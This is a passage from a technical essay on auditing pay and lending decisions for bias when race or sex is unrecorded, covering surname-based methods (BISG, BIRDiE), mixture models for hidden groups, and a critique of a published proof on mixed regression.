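Subtracting gives 0.8(M − N) = 0.16, so the gap is 0.20, with M = 0.60 and N = 0.40. The weighted estimator counts each Ames as 0.9 of a member and each Bell as 0.1, which gives averages of 0.564 for members and 0.436 for non-members, a gap of only 0.128. McCartan and colleagues prove that, within one place, the weighted estimator and a regression on these probabilities agree only if names identify race perfectly or the weighted estimator finds no difference between the races, so an auditor has to decide which method's assumption to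 believe.

With real data there is one equation for each surname and one unknown for each race. The auditor can solve the equations if the racial make-up of surnames varies in at least as many independent ways as there are races. There are far more surnames than races, so the auditor can use the spare equations as a partial check. In the example, a third surname split evenly between the groups should have an average of 0.50.

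Ordinary regression could solve the equations approximately, but in a small town it might return an approval rate below zero or above 100%. BIRDiE uses the EM algorithm instead:

1. Take each person's BISG probabilities, and choose a starting outcome rate for each race in each place.
2. For each person, multiply the BISG probability of each race by the rate at which people of that race in that place have this person's outcome. Divide each product by the sum of the products. The results are the updated group probabilities.
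3. Recalculate the outcome rates, counting everyone in each race in proportion to the updated probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rates stop changing.

If the auditor of Ames and Bell starts from the weighted estimates, the first round raises the estimated gap from 0.128 to 0.174, the second raises it to 0.190, and further rounds bring it to 0.20. The rounds also update each applicant's probability of being a member. Someone named Ames starts at 90% and ends at 93% if the lender approved the application or 86% if not. Because the updated probabilities take the outcome into account, applying the weighted estimator to them also gives 0.20.

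The auditor must also decide how much the estimated rates can vary between places. Separate rates for every place allow for local differences, but a ZIP code with three Asian residents provides almost no information about Asian residents' rates there. A single set of rates for the whole country ignores real differences. McCartan and colleagues recommend a compromise that pulls the estimates for places with little data towards the overall average. Their version handles outcomes that fall into categories, so an auditor of salaries would have to group them into bands.

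### Testing BIRDiE on voters

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a random sample of one million voters from North Carolina's October 2022 voter file, after excluding the 22.1% of records that lacked race or did not match a commercial voter file. They hid the voters' self-reported race and estimated how much higher the Democratic registration rate was among Black voters than among White voters. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points. The weighted estimator gave 24.1 and proxy labels gave 32.5. BIRDiE gave 47.9 with separate rates for each place and 48.5 with the recommended compromise. The compromise removed about 80% of the weighted estimator's error.

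The improvement was mainly for Black and White voters and those in the "other" category. All the methods did about equally well for Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters. BIRDiE's estimates of party registration were almost as good with county data as with census blocks, even though labelling each voter with the most likely race was right 76.2% of the time with counties and 79.6% with blocks. The updated probabilities raised the share of correct labels from 79.6% to 82.9%.

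Party registration is a favourable test for BIRDiE because Black and White neighbours often belong to different parties, which makes the weighted estimator inaccurate, and because no official chooses a voter's party after reading the voter's name. If a lender's decisions differ less between neighbours of different races than party registration does, the weighted estimator has less error for BIRDiE to remove.

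A regression audit also has to compare people who are alike in the allowed factors. The auditor can treat each combination of factor and outcome, such as "good credit, approved", as a single outcome. If there are many combinations, it is easier to run BIRDiE first on the factor and then on the outcome, using the updated race probabilities from the first run in the second. Both methods require surnames to be unrelated to the factor and the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. McCartan and colleagues tried both methods by estimating party registration separately for people who did and did not vote in 2020. Any share of the electorate calculated from the results would be off by at most about 5 percentage points, compared with up to 15 for proxy labels and 20 for the weighted estimator.

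Chasalow and colleagues more recently tested BIRDiE on the 2026 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, using probabilities from ℓBISG, their list-based method. The estimated Democratic share of Black voters was off by an average of 2.3 points across Florida's counties and 2.6 points across North Carolina's. Adding first names cut these errors to 0.8 and 1.4 points. This improvement is somewhat surprising. McCartan and colleagues had warned that first names might break the assumption because parents choose them, and the choice may reflect income or education.

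### Who claims the mortgage-interest deduction

American homeowners can deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income, but only if they itemise their deductions, which about 10% of taxpayers do. The Treasury estimates that the deduction cost $25 billion in 2019. McCartan and colleagues applied BIRDiE to about 17 million tax returns from that year, a random tenth of the total. They sorted the deductions into 11 bands, including one for people who claimed nothing.

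| Race of the main filer | Share who claim | Average claim among claimants | Average over all filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.6% | $13,500 | $1,400 |
| Black | 6.5% | $9,700 | $600 |
| Hispanic | 4.6% | $13,000 | $600 |
| Asian | 12% | $17,300 | $2,100 |

Black and Hispanic filers get the same average deduction for different reasons. Black filers claim it more often than Hispanic filers but deduct less when they do. Black filers claim about as often as one would expect from the share of them who have a mortgage. Hispanic filers claim 2.5 percentage points less often than their share with a mortgage would predict, so equal home ownership alone would not equalise the benefit.

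There is no recorded race to check these figures against. The Asian figures are probably the least reliable, because Asian surnames indicate national origin, and incomes differ a lot between, for example, Indian and Vietnamese Americans.

### How the surname assumption fails

A surname can be related to the outcome within a race for several reasons, including national origin. A loan officer may react to the name itself. A political campaign may use surnames to decide whom to contact, which would affect turnout.

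Even a small effect of this kind can badly distort the estimate. Suppose people named Ames do 0.08 better than people named Bell of the same group. The observed averages of 0.58 and 0.42 would then imply a true gap of 0.10, but the two equations would still give 0.20. The error is the name effect divided by the difference between the two surnames' shares of group members, here 0.08/0.8. If members made up 60% of people named Ames and 40% of people named Bell, the same name effect would add 0.40 to the estimated gap. The method is therefore most sensitive to name effects when the groups share many surnames, as Black and White Americans do, although the North Carolina result shows that it can still work for them.

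The spare equations do not always reveal the problem. If outcomes in both groups fall steadily as a surname becomes more typical of members, all surnames still fit the same straight line, and the estimated gap includes the whole name effect.

McCartan and colleagues suggest a test based on where surnames come from. They used 1930 census records and a list of about 3,000 Asian surnames to sort North Carolina's voters into nine surname groups, such as names common among southern and eastern European immigrants. Within each race and county, voters with names typical of long-settled families were slightly more likely to be Republicans, but most of the correlations were only about 0.01. When they allowed party registration to differ by surname group, the estimated rates changed by 1 percentage point on average and by 3.6 at most. This is reassuring about national origin, but the test could miss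 a similar relationship between surnames and wealth within one of the nine groups.

Errors in BISG's probabilities also carry over into BIRDiE's estimates. If members actually make up 80% of people named Ames and 20% of those named Bell, the true gap is 0.16/0.6, or 0.27 instead of 0.20. BISG assumes that names and places are unrelated within a race. For most groups, Chasalow and colleagues found larger errors where the two were more strongly related.

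The weighted estimator is the better choice in some audits. A pricing algorithm that uses only recorded information cannot charge two people with identical records different prices because of their race. If the group probabilities account for everything the algorithm uses, the weighted estimator is correct even if the algorithm uses surnames, which would bias BIRDiE. Such probabilities are hard to obtain because the census does not publish race by surname, address and credit score.

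### Inferring the group from other features

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, infer the group from other columns in the file, such as age and marital status, instead of using name tables. They do this to build fairer prediction rules, but an audit could also use the inference step.

They treat the file as a mixture of groups with different typical features. For continuous features, each group's values follow a bell curve with its own average, and all the curves have the same spread. For categorical features, each group has its own probability for every category, and the features are independent within groups, as in the loan example. Lin and Booth fit the mixture with the EM algorithm, without using outcomes.

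Lin and Booth then calculate how far apart the groups must be for accurate labels. With two equally large groups and one bell-curve feature, the group averages must be 3.3 standard deviations apart for 95% of labels to be right. Few features in a personnel or loan file differ that much between men and women or between races. With three groups that make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the file, their formula requires neighbouring averages to be about 4.3 standard deviations apart, and a simulation gave the same result.

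Categorical features can satisfy the conditions for a unique solution and still produce poor labels. One of the simulations uses three yes-or-no features with rates of 20%, 60% and 20% in one group and 40%, 30% and 50% in the other. When the groups are the same size, Lin and Booth's formula labels 69% of people correctly. Accuracy rises towards 100% as one group becomes very small, but so would the accuracy of labelling everyone as the majority. The formulas also assume that the analyst already knows the averages and probabilities, which in practice contain errors.

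On real data, Lin and Booth measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen group member gets a higher probability of belonging to the group than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They compared their method with FairWS, an earlier neural-network method.

| Dataset | Attribute to infer | Lin and Booth | FairWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (45,221 income records) | Sex | 0.70 | 0.76 |
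| COMPAS (11,750 criminal records) | Race, in two categories | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Arrhythmia (452 heart patients) | Sex | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The Adult result is weaker than it looks. The method inferred sex from age, marital status and relationship status, and relationship status has separate categories for husbands and wives, which reveal the sex of nearly everyone in them. The score was probably modest because the clearest division in these three columns is between married and unmarried people, not between men and women.

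The same thing can happen in any file. For example, an insurer's records of mileage, car value and driving experience may divide most clearly into retired and working drivers. A two-group mixture would then separate retired from working drivers, whichever protected group the auditor wanted to study. If that protected group is equally common among both, the auditor can't learn how the insurer treats it from the difference in premiums between the two.

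The choice of features can also make the inferred groups partly reflect the outcome. For COMPAS, Lin and Booth inferred race partly from the defendant's risk score, which is itself a prediction of reoffending. The inferred groups may therefore differ in risk as much as in race, and the difference in risk alone would make their reoffending rates differ.

After estimating the groups, Lin and Booth remove the part of each feature that the group probabilities predict, and penalise predictions that still differ between groups. On COMPAS, this reduced the largest difference in error rates between groups from 0.242 to 0.130, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 68.1% to 67.8%. But they caution that they assess fairness relative to the estimated attribute, so the true groups may get less protection than such figures suggest.

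When it is unclear which columns carry information about the group, Lin and Booth fit a separate mixture to each candidate column and choose among the results. In one simulation, the hidden group shifted two features, only one of which affected the outcome. The procedure tended to select the other feature when its shift was larger. This did not make the labels worse, because both features reflected the same group, but in real data the most clearly divided column may reflect something else.

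Their rule for yes-or-no outcomes would be a poor one for an audit because it favours the candidate grouping with the smallest difference in outcomes between the inferred groups, in some cases balanced against accuracy. An auditor who used it would be choosing the grouping that shows the least bias.

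## How far apart groups must be for outcomes alone to reveal them

When a file has no surnames, addresses or other proxies, the auditor has only the residuals, which in the salary model are γz + e, and must look for the groups in the shape of their distribution. In a favourable case, the groups are equal in size, the noise is normal (it follows a bell curve), and the auditor already knows the right coefficients for the allowed factors.

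### Labelling people by their residuals

The best rule is to label people by the sign of their residual, because the favoured group's bell curve is the higher of the two above zero. The rule's error rate is Φ(−γ/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. At a separation γ/σ of 0.1, the rule mislabels 46% of people, hardly better than tossing a coin. The error rate is 16% at a separation of 1 and 2.3% at 2.

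A better labelling method would not lower this error rate much. *Sharp optimal recovery in the two component Gaussian Mixture Model* (Ndaoud, 2018) proves that every method's worst-case error rate is at least a fixed multiple of it, however many records the auditor collects.

A histogram can also miss the groups, because the combined curve bends upward halfway between the two centres, creating two peaks, only when γ exceeds σ. In the salary example, the noise has a standard deviation of $4,000, so the gap between groups would have to exceed $8,000 to produce two peaks. The actual gap is $4,000, so the histogram has only one.

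Some methods come with a guarantee of exact recovery, which means labelling every person in the sample correctly, up to swapping the names of the two groups. The expected number of errors among n people is n·Φ(−γ/σ), and exact recovery requires this to be well below one. Since Φ(−t) shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2), the separation γ/σ has to be at least about √(2 ln n). Ndaoud proves that, in large samples, exact recovery is nearly certain at separations a fixed percentage above this threshold and impossible a fixed percentage below it. *Cutoff for exact recovery of Gaussian mixture models* (2020) gives the same threshold.

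The required separation is about 3.5 for 400 recruits, a gap of nearly $28,000 in the salary example, and 5.3 for a million people. Exact recovery is harder in a larger file because each extra person is another who could be assigned to the wrong group.

### Detecting a gap without labels

An auditor who only wants to know whether there are two groups can use all the residuals together. Because z² is always 1 and the noise is unrelated to z, a residual r has

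E r² = γ² + σ²

E r⁴ = γ⁴ + 6γ²σ² + 3σ⁴

The excess kurtosis of a distribution is E r⁴/(E r²)² − 3. It is zero for a bell curve and negative for a distribution with thinner tails. Here it equals

−2γ⁴/(γ² + σ²)²

With n people and normal residuals, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is about √(24/n), so the expected excess kurtosis is two standard errors from zero when n = 24(1 + σ²/γ²)⁴. If the file records the group, the standard error of γ is σ/√n, and an audit needs only n = 4σ²/γ² people for γ to be two standard errors from zero.

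| Group gap | Separation | People mislabelled by the sign rule | Sample needed without labels | Sample needed with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 0.1 | 46% | 2.5 billion | 400 |
| 0.5σ | 0.25 | 40% | 2 million | 64 |
| 1σ | 0.5 | 31% | 15,000 | 16 |
| 2σ | 1 | 16% | 384 | 4 |

The smallest sample sizes are rough estimates because the standard errors are large-sample approximations. A signal of two standard errors passes the usual 5% test only about half the time. Passing it 80% of the time takes about twice as many people in both columns, so the comparison between them stays the same. Once the gap is small, halving it quadruples the sample needed with labels and multiplies the sample needed without them by about 250.

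Audits need this many people in large part because σ is unknown. A hidden gap raises the variance of the residuals by γ², and an auditor who knew σ could detect that increase directly. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about 128 people for a gap of one σ and 80,000 for a gap of 0.2σ. But few auditors can independently learn how much salaries would vary without the gap.

Groups of unequal size are easier to detect because they skew the distribution, although pay is often skewed even without them. If a fifth of the recruits earn one σ less than the rest, a test of skewness needs about 4,100 people instead of 15,000.

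The kurtosis test also depends on the noise being normal, and small departures from normality can cause errors that a larger sample would not correct. A gap of one σ produces an excess kurtosis of only −0.08. Suppose there is no gap, but an analyst has cleaned the file by deleting everyone more than three standard deviations from the prediction. This removes about 3 people in 1,000 and gives the remaining residuals an excess kurtosis of −0.17. An auditor who used that figure in the formula would infer a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. Conversely, noise with an excess kurtosis of +0.125, whose tails are very slightly heavier than a normal curve's, would exactly cancel the effect of a real gap of one σ on the kurtosis.

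### A gap made by the labelling itself

If an auditor labels people by the sign of their residuals and then runs the ordinary regression with those labels, the result will always show a gap between the groups, whether or not one exists.

Suppose the firm treats everyone alike, so that the residuals are normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the auditor labels people by the sign of their residuals. The positive group averages √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.8σ, and the negative group averages about −0.8σ, a gap of about 1.6σ. The labels also account for 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of the residuals. With 400 people, an ordinary significance test would put this gap more than 26 standard errors from zero, because the test is designed for labels that were not made from the outcomes.

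The size of the gap that the split produces also does not show whether a hidden group exists. In the salary example, the true gap is $4,000, the residuals have a standard deviation of about $4,470, and the split produces a gap of about $7,160. In a firm with the same standard deviation but no hidden group, the split would produce a gap of about $7,140.

Repeating the procedure doesn't change the labels, because the new regression puts the centres of the two groups at ±0.8σ and everyone is already closer to the centre of their own group. The EM algorithm is less prone to this error because it uses probabilities of group membership and compares the residuals with what normal noise would produce, but it still needs a proper test of whether the second group exists.

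### Tests of one component against two

The standard approach is a likelihood ratio test. The auditor fits one bell curve to the residuals, then a mixture of two, and calculates how probable the data are under each. The test statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities. A mixture of two never fits worse than a single curve, so the auditor must know how large the statistic gets by chance. In ordinary problems, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution whose shape depends on the number of extra parameters, a result known as Wilks' theorem.

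Wilks's theorem does not apply here because it requires each distribution to correspond to one set of parameter values, and a single bell curve corresponds to infinitely many mixtures. The second group can have a share of zero and any average, or the two groups can have equal averages and any shares. Fitting the mixture means searching all these values for the best fit, which is similar to running many tests and reporting the most striking one.

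*Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) describes another difficulty, specific to the normal distribution, which is that the second derivative of the density with respect to the mean is twice the first derivative with respect to the variance. Splitting the distribution into two slightly separated halves therefore has almost the same effect as widening it, so a small gap shows up only in the kurtosis when σ is unknown.

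*On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (Shi and Drton, 2024) recounts statisticians' decades-long search for a replacement distribution. Wolfe proposed doubling the usual degrees of freedom in 1971, and Hartigan proposed a smaller correction in 1977. In 1988, simulations by Thode and colleagues showed that the distribution was still unstable with 1,000 observations. Hartigan had by then conjectured that, in a simple version of the problem, the statistic has no limiting distribution and grows without bound as the sample grows. Liu and Shao completed the proof in 2004. The growth is extremely slow, in proportion to log log n, which is 1.9 for a thousand people and 3.0 for a billion.

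If the two groups can also have different amounts of noise, the likelihood has no maximum. The fitting procedure can centre one group's curve on a single person's outcome and shrink the curve's width towards zero, which makes the likelihood grow without limit.

One remedy is to penalize estimates that put a group's share close to zero or one, which under suitable conditions gives the statistic a known distribution. The EM test builds on this idea. Another remedy is the parametric bootstrap, in which the auditor generates many artificial files from the fitted single curve, calculates the statistic for each, and checks how often it exceeds the statistic from the real file.

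A newer option is the split likelihood ratio test, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan introduced in 2020:

1. Divide the file at random into two parts.
2. Fit the two-group mixture to the first part only.
3. Fit the single curve to the second part.
4. Calculate how probable the second part is under each fitted model, and divide the mixture's figure by the single curve's.
5. Reject the single curve at the 5% level if the ratio exceeds 20.

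If there is only one curve, the ratio averages at most 1, so it exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. Simulations by other researchers suggested that the test is cautious and may miss real mixtures. But Shi and Drton prove that, as samples grow, it can detect departures of the same order as the ordinary likelihood ratio test can. Their proof covers the case where the single curve's mean and variance are known, which is easier than an auditor's problem.

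All these tests compare one bell curve with two, so a rejection may only mean that the noise is not normally distributed. Even real groups may be unrelated to a protected attribute. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) describes data on teenagers' marijuana use that divided into a group of never-users and a group at much higher risk of becoming users. Boys and girls were about equally likely to belong to the higher-risk group.

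The number of groups found also depends on how the model uses recorded traits. In the same work, an analysis of 1,083 Irish voters' preferences compared several ways of including age and satisfaction with the government. The best-fitting number of voting blocs was four when these traits predicted which bloc a voter belonged to, three when the model left them out, and one when they could affect only the preferences within each bloc.

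### Groups with different slopes

So far the groups have differed by a constant amount. A firm might instead reward skill more in one group than in the other. Statisticians call the general model a mixture of regressions. In this model, each person's outcome follows one of several regression equations, and the file does not record which one.

Suppose a point of skill adds $12,000 to salary in one group and $8,000 in the other, with no other difference. The gap between the groups then grows from zero at average skill to $8,000 at two points above average. A regression that ignores the groups finds a slope of $10,000 and leaves residuals of ±2x + e, in thousands of dollars, where x is skill relative to the average and e is noise. The standard deviation of these residuals is $4,000 at average skill and about $5,700 at two points above or below it. This is easier to detect than a constant gap,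 because the auditor can compare the spread at different skill levels without knowing σ, the standard deviation of e. But the spread of pay may also grow with skill for reasons unrelated to any group.

When slopes can differ between groups, an auditor may also be unable to tell which clusters of outcomes belong to the same group. Suppose the only allowed factor is whether a recruit has a degree. Salaries cluster around $30,000 and $40,000 among recruits without a degree, and around $50,000 and $60,000 among those with one. If the two groups are equal in size, the data fit two explanations equally well. Either one group earns $10,000 less with or without a degree, or the group that earns less without a degree earns more with one.

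Noel and Schiltz recount in *Identifiability of Finite Mixture Models with underlying Normal Distribution* that researchers long believed such ambiguities could not arise with normal noise, until Hennig published counterexamples in 2000. With one factor, having more distinct values of the factor than groups is enough to rule out the ambiguity. In the example, a third level of education would do this if each level added the same amount within a group, because only one way of connecting the clusters would give straight lines.

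Yes-or-no factors can make it impossible to tell from outcomes how groups differ, even without noise. *A Convex Formulation for Mixed Regression with Two Components* (Chen, Yi and Caramanis, 2013) gives an example with two equally sized groups and two factors, each equal to +1 or −1 at random. In the first version, the outcome equals the first factor in one group and its opposite in the other. In the second version, the outcome depends on the second factor in the same way. Both versions produce every combination of factors and outcome equally often, so an auditor can't distinguish them with any amount of data.

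### Fitting the mixture

Two related procedures are in common use. Alternating minimisation assigns each person to the equation that fits them better, runs a separate regression for each group, and repeats. The EM algorithm replaces the assignments with probabilities. When the two groups are equal in size and have exactly opposite coefficients, θ and −θ, each round of EM takes a simple form. The analyst multiplies each outcome y by

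tanh(y·(x·θ)/σ²)

and regresses the result on x to get the new θ. The multiplier is the difference between the person's two group probabilities. It is close to +1 or −1 for people whose group is clear and close to zero for the rest.

Both procedures can settle on a wrong answer, and the general problem is computationally intractable. The guarantees therefore rely on special conditions, usually two groups and independent, normally distributed factors. *Global Convergence of the EM Algorithm* (Kwon, Qian and colleagues, 2018) proves that EM finds the right answer from a random start under such conditions. With three or more groups, EM may fail, and the known guarantees require well-separated groups and starting values close to the truth. This seriously limits audits by race, which usually involve more than two groups.

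Kwon, Ho and Caramanis (2020), in *On the Minimax Optimality of the EM Algorithm*, worked out how accurate EM is for two equal groups with opposite coefficients and known σ. Let d be the number of factors and η the length of θ divided by σ, so that η plays the part of the separation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in θ, in units of σ, is

- √(d/n) when η is large;
- √(d/n)/η when η is below about 1 but above (d/n)^¼;
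- (d/n)^¼ when η is smaller still.

With d = 10 factors and n = 100,000 people, √(d/n) is 0.01 and (d/n)^¼ is 0.1. A regression with recorded labels would have an error of about 0.01, however large the difference between the groups. Without labels, the error is about 0.1 when the difference is smaller than 0.1, so the auditor cannot tell such a difference from zero. These rates match known lower bounds on the error of any method, up to logarithmic terms, so a better algorithm would not remove the problem.

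EM also becomes slow when the groups differ little or not at all. Luo and Hashemi (2025), in *Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression*, studied fitting two groups to data that contain only one, where the correct difference is zero. If the analyst starts by assuming the groups are equal in size, making the estimated difference ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. An auditor who stops early may report a difference that further rounds would have shrunk. The estimate shrinks much faster when the starting shares are clearly unequal.

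Most of this theory assumes the groups' shares are known. *Structural Properties, Cycloid Trajectories and Non-Asymptotic Guarantees of EM Algorithm* (Luo and Hashemi, 2025) proves that EM converges from any starting point even when the shares are unknown, but its guarantees for finite samples cover only data without noise.

The convex method of Chen, Yi and Caramanis avoids the need for good starting values by removing the labels from the problem. Without noise, everyone's outcome satisfies one of two equations, y = x·β₁ or y = x·β₂, so for every person

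(y − x·β₁)(y − x·β₂) = 0

Multiplying this out leaves an equation in two unknowns that are the same for everybody: the average of the two coefficient lists and a table of products of their entries. The equation is linear in both, so a computer can solve for them reliably, with a penalty that favours simple tables. The method then forms a second table by multiplying the entries of the average by one another, and subtracts the first table from it. The result depends only on the difference between the two coefficient lists, and its main eigenvector, suitably scaled, is half that difference. Adding this to the average gives one group's coefficients, and subtracting it gives the other's. For two groups of nearly equal size, the method is essentially as accurate as EM. It is not designed to label people, and according to the paper, noise generally makes the correct labels impossible to recover.

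Spectral methods based on tensors, which are tables with three or more dimensions, can handle more than two groups. They relate the cube of the outcome to products of three factors at a time and break the resulting table into one piece per group. They need a sample that grows with the sixth power of the number of factors, so doubling the number of factors multiplies the required sample by 64. The sample the convex method needs grows only in proportion to the number of factors.

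In *Sparse Mixed Linear Regression with Guarantees*, Barik and Honorio (2022) guarantee exact group labels by assuming that every person's outcome fits their own group's equation better than the other group's.

### ROME and the group information it needs

*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses mixtures of regressions to improve predictions for the groups where they are least accurate. The method, ROME, finds hidden groups, but it uses recorded sensitive attributes such as sex, race and income to do so. The unknown is which combinations of these attributes matter.

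ROME comes in two versions. ROME-EM predicts each person's group probabilities from the sensitive attributes and fits a separate linear regression for each group. These regressions can leave out the sensitive attributes. ROME-EM then combines them using weights chosen to protect against bad results in any group. ROME-MoE replaces the linear equations with neural networks. One network uses the sensitive attributes to set the weight of each of several prediction networks, which take only the other factors as input. Training penalises both the average error and the error of the hidden group with the largest error.

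In simulations with four hidden groups and 8,000 people, ROME-EM reduced the average squared error for the worst-served group by about 11% compared with a single regression. This test was favourable because the simulated data followed the model's own assumptions and the procedure started from the true group labels with half of them scrambled. ROME-EM had neither advantage on three real datasets, where it sometimes failed to converge or produced nearly identical equations for all groups.

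ROME-MoE did better on the real data. It reduced the worst-group error by about 2% for law students' records, 9% for crime rates in American communities and 11% for census survey data, compared with the best method that kept sensitive attributes out of its predictions. These were prediction errors, so a low figure does not mean that the groups have equal outcomes. Liu and colleagues do not assume that the hidden groups match demographic categories, and they measured the worst-group error on groups defined from the recorded attributes. An auditor whose file lacks those columns could not run ROME as designed or check its results this way.

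## Solving for the regression and the hidden labels together

The EM algorithm gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. The method Barik and Honorio proposed in 2021 instead gives each person a definite label, and chooses the labels and the regression coefficients at the same time. Under its unusually strong guarantee, the method should label everyone correctly and pick the relevant factors out of a long list if the file has enough people. But the guarantee requires the noise to shrink as the file grows, and one step of the proof fails.

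### A label for every person

The method looks for the coefficients w and the labels zᵢ, each +1 or −1, that minimise

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·w − γzᵢ)² + λ‖w‖₁

Without the term γzᵢ, this is the ordinary LASSO with penalty λ‖w‖₁. The auditor has to supply γ, which is half the group gap, and so needs an estimate of the quantity the audit is meant to measure.

If the labels were recorded, finding w would be an ordinary LASSO problem. Finding w and the labels together is much harder, because 400 recruits can be labelled in 2⁴⁰⁰ ways. Barik and Honorio state that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof in their supplement wrongly treats a certain matrix as arbitrary when it is always a projection, but the conclusion is still right. If every outcome is zero and the columns of x span everything at right angles to a given list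 of whole numbers, then without a penalty the error can reach zero only if the labels divide the list into two sets with equal sums. Finding such a division is a standard NP-hard problem.

### Relaxing the labels

A relaxation replaces a hard problem with a looser one that may be easier to solve. Barik and Honorio arrange the labels in a square table Z with n + 1 rows. The top left corner is 1, the rest of the first row and column contains the labels, and the other cells contain the products zᵢzⱼ. The relaxed problem requires only that Z have 1s on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, which is true of every table built from labels of exactly +1 or −1. The first row can therefore contain soft labels ζᵢ anywhere between −1 and +1.

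Write rᵢ for the residual yᵢ − xᵢ·w. The relaxed error is then

(1/n) Σ rᵢ² − (2γ/n) Σ rᵢζᵢ + γ²

The products of different people's labels don't appear in it. For any fixed w, the error is smallest when each ζᵢ is +1 for a positive residual and −1 for a negative one, which leaves

(1/n) Σ (|rᵢ| − γ)²

The original problem gives the same expression, because its best label for a fixed w is also the sign of the residual. Both problems therefore reduce to choosing w to minimise this average plus the penalty. A fast method that solved every relaxed problem would also solve the original, which is NP-hard, so the relaxation is no easier. The auditor also doesn't need the table, which would have a trillion cells for a million people.

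### Invex functions

Barik and Honorio's case for the relaxation depends on invexity. A function is invex if every stationary point, meaning a point where the function is level in every direction, is a global minimum. Convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, have this property, but so do some functions that are not convex. *Invex Programs* (Barik, Sra and Honorio, 2023) gives the example x² + 3 sin² x, whose graph curves upward in some places and downward in others, but is level only at its minimum, x = 0.

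Formally, a function φ is invex if there is some η for which

φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ η(a, b)·∇φ(b)

for every a and b, where ∇φ(b) is the slope at b. If the slope is zero, the right-hand side is zero too, so no a can give a lower value than b. For convex functions, η(a, b) is simply a − b.

With constraints, the best allowed point often lies on an edge where the slope is not zero. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the idea of a stationary point to such problems. Roughly, a point meets them if no small permitted change would improve the result to first order. Hanson proved in 1981 that a point meeting these conditions is the best overall if the objective and the constraints are all invex *with the same η*. Barik and Honorio aim to show that the relaxed problem is invex, find a solution with the correct labels that meets the KKT conditions, and conclude from Hanson's result that no allowed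 point is better.

### The theorem

The guarantee has these assumptions:

- The outcomes follow y = x·w + γz + e, and the auditor knows γ.
- Only s of the d coefficients in w are nonzero.
- The factors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve. None of the s relevant factors is a weighted sum of the others.
- The irrelevant factors do not follow the relevant ones too closely, a condition called mutual incoherence. If an analyst regressed any irrelevant factor on the s relevant ones, the absolute sizes of the coefficients would add up to at most 1 − α, for some α above zero.
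- The number of people is at least of order s³ log d, and λ is at least a stated level.
- The noise is independent, averages zero and also has thin tails. Its standard deviation is k/√(log n) for some constant k, where log is the natural logarithm.

Barik and Honorio's theorem states that, under these conditions, the relaxed problem has a single best solution, in which every label is correct and every irrelevant factor has a coefficient of zero. Relevant coefficients also have the right sign if they are not too small. The chance of failure shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

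The number of columns hardly affects the required sample size, since going from 100 columns to 500 raises log d by only 35%. The number of relevant factors matters far more, because doubling it multiplies s³ by eight. Mutual incoherence is harder to judge from real data. A neighbourhood score that rises by 0.6 with each unit of education and 0.6 with each unit of experience would violate it, because the coefficients add up to 1.2.

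### The proof and the shrinking noise

The proof uses a primal-dual witness, a solution built from facts the auditor lacks. Barik and Honorio set the labels to their true values, run the LASSO on the relevant factors alone and set every other coefficient to zero. They then add a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how strongly that constraint affects the solution, and check that the result meets the KKT conditions.

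One of the two difficult checks is that no irrelevant factor would improve the fit enough to justify its penalty. The true labels cancel out of this calculation, so it is the same as for a LASSO with recorded labels, and mutual incoherence ensures that the check passes.

The other check requires the table of multipliers to have no negative eigenvalues. This holds exactly when none of the numbers (γ/n)·rᵢzᵢ is negative, meaning that nobody's residual has the opposite sign to their true label. In effect, the method labels people by the sign of their residual, and it succeeds only if that rule makes no mistakes in the file.

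By the proof's bound, the chance that at least one person breaks the rule is at most about

n·exp(−γ²/(8σ²))

once the error in w is negligible. For a fixed σ, this rises with n. Putting in σ = k/√(log n) turns it into n raised to the power 1 − γ²/(8k²), which falls with n if γ is large enough. To get the promised failure rate of 1/n by this route, γ must be at least about 4k. That requirement is missing from the theorem's stated conditions, and no sample size makes up for it.

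The bound is also looser than necessary. With normal noise, a sharper count replaces the 8 with a 2, and failures then die out if γ exceeds √2·k. This is the √(2 log n) limit on the separation that every exact labelling method faces. The limit still applies under the noise assumption, which lowers σ just fast enough to keep a large gap above it at every sample size.

Hiring more people does not make anyone's salary easier to predict, so we have no reason to expect real noise to shrink as the file grows. Yet if salaries vary by $4,000 around the prediction in a file of 400 recruits, under the assumption they would vary by only about $2,630 in a file of a million.

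The theorem's penalty also seems to contain a slip, because λ is set proportional to √(log d)/n. With 1,000 people and 100 factors, the tail bound in Barik and Honorio's supplement then puts the upper limit on the probability of failure far above 1, which is uninformative. Setting λ proportional to √(log d/n) fixes the argument. The slip probably does little harm in files of a few thousand people, because the constant in front is as large as 128.

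### A stationary point that is not the best

The more serious problem is that the printed proof of invexity covers the objective but not the constraints. Invexity is almost automatic for the objective alone, because any function without stationary points is invex. Without constraints, the objective has no stationary points, since its gradient with respect to Z is a matrix with γ²/n along most of its diagonal and so is never zero.

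Hanson's result requires the constraints to be invex with the same η as the objective. The proof does not show this, and it is false in general, because a move in the direction given by η can change the 1s on the diagonal of Z. Barik and colleagues later wrote out the problem with different η's for the objective and the constraints, so Hanson's result does not apply to that version either.

The gap matters in an example with three people. Their outcomes are 0, 2 and 2, x = 1 for everyone, γ = 1, and there is no penalty.

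| w | Residuals | Labels | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 1, 1 | −1, +1, +1 | 0 |
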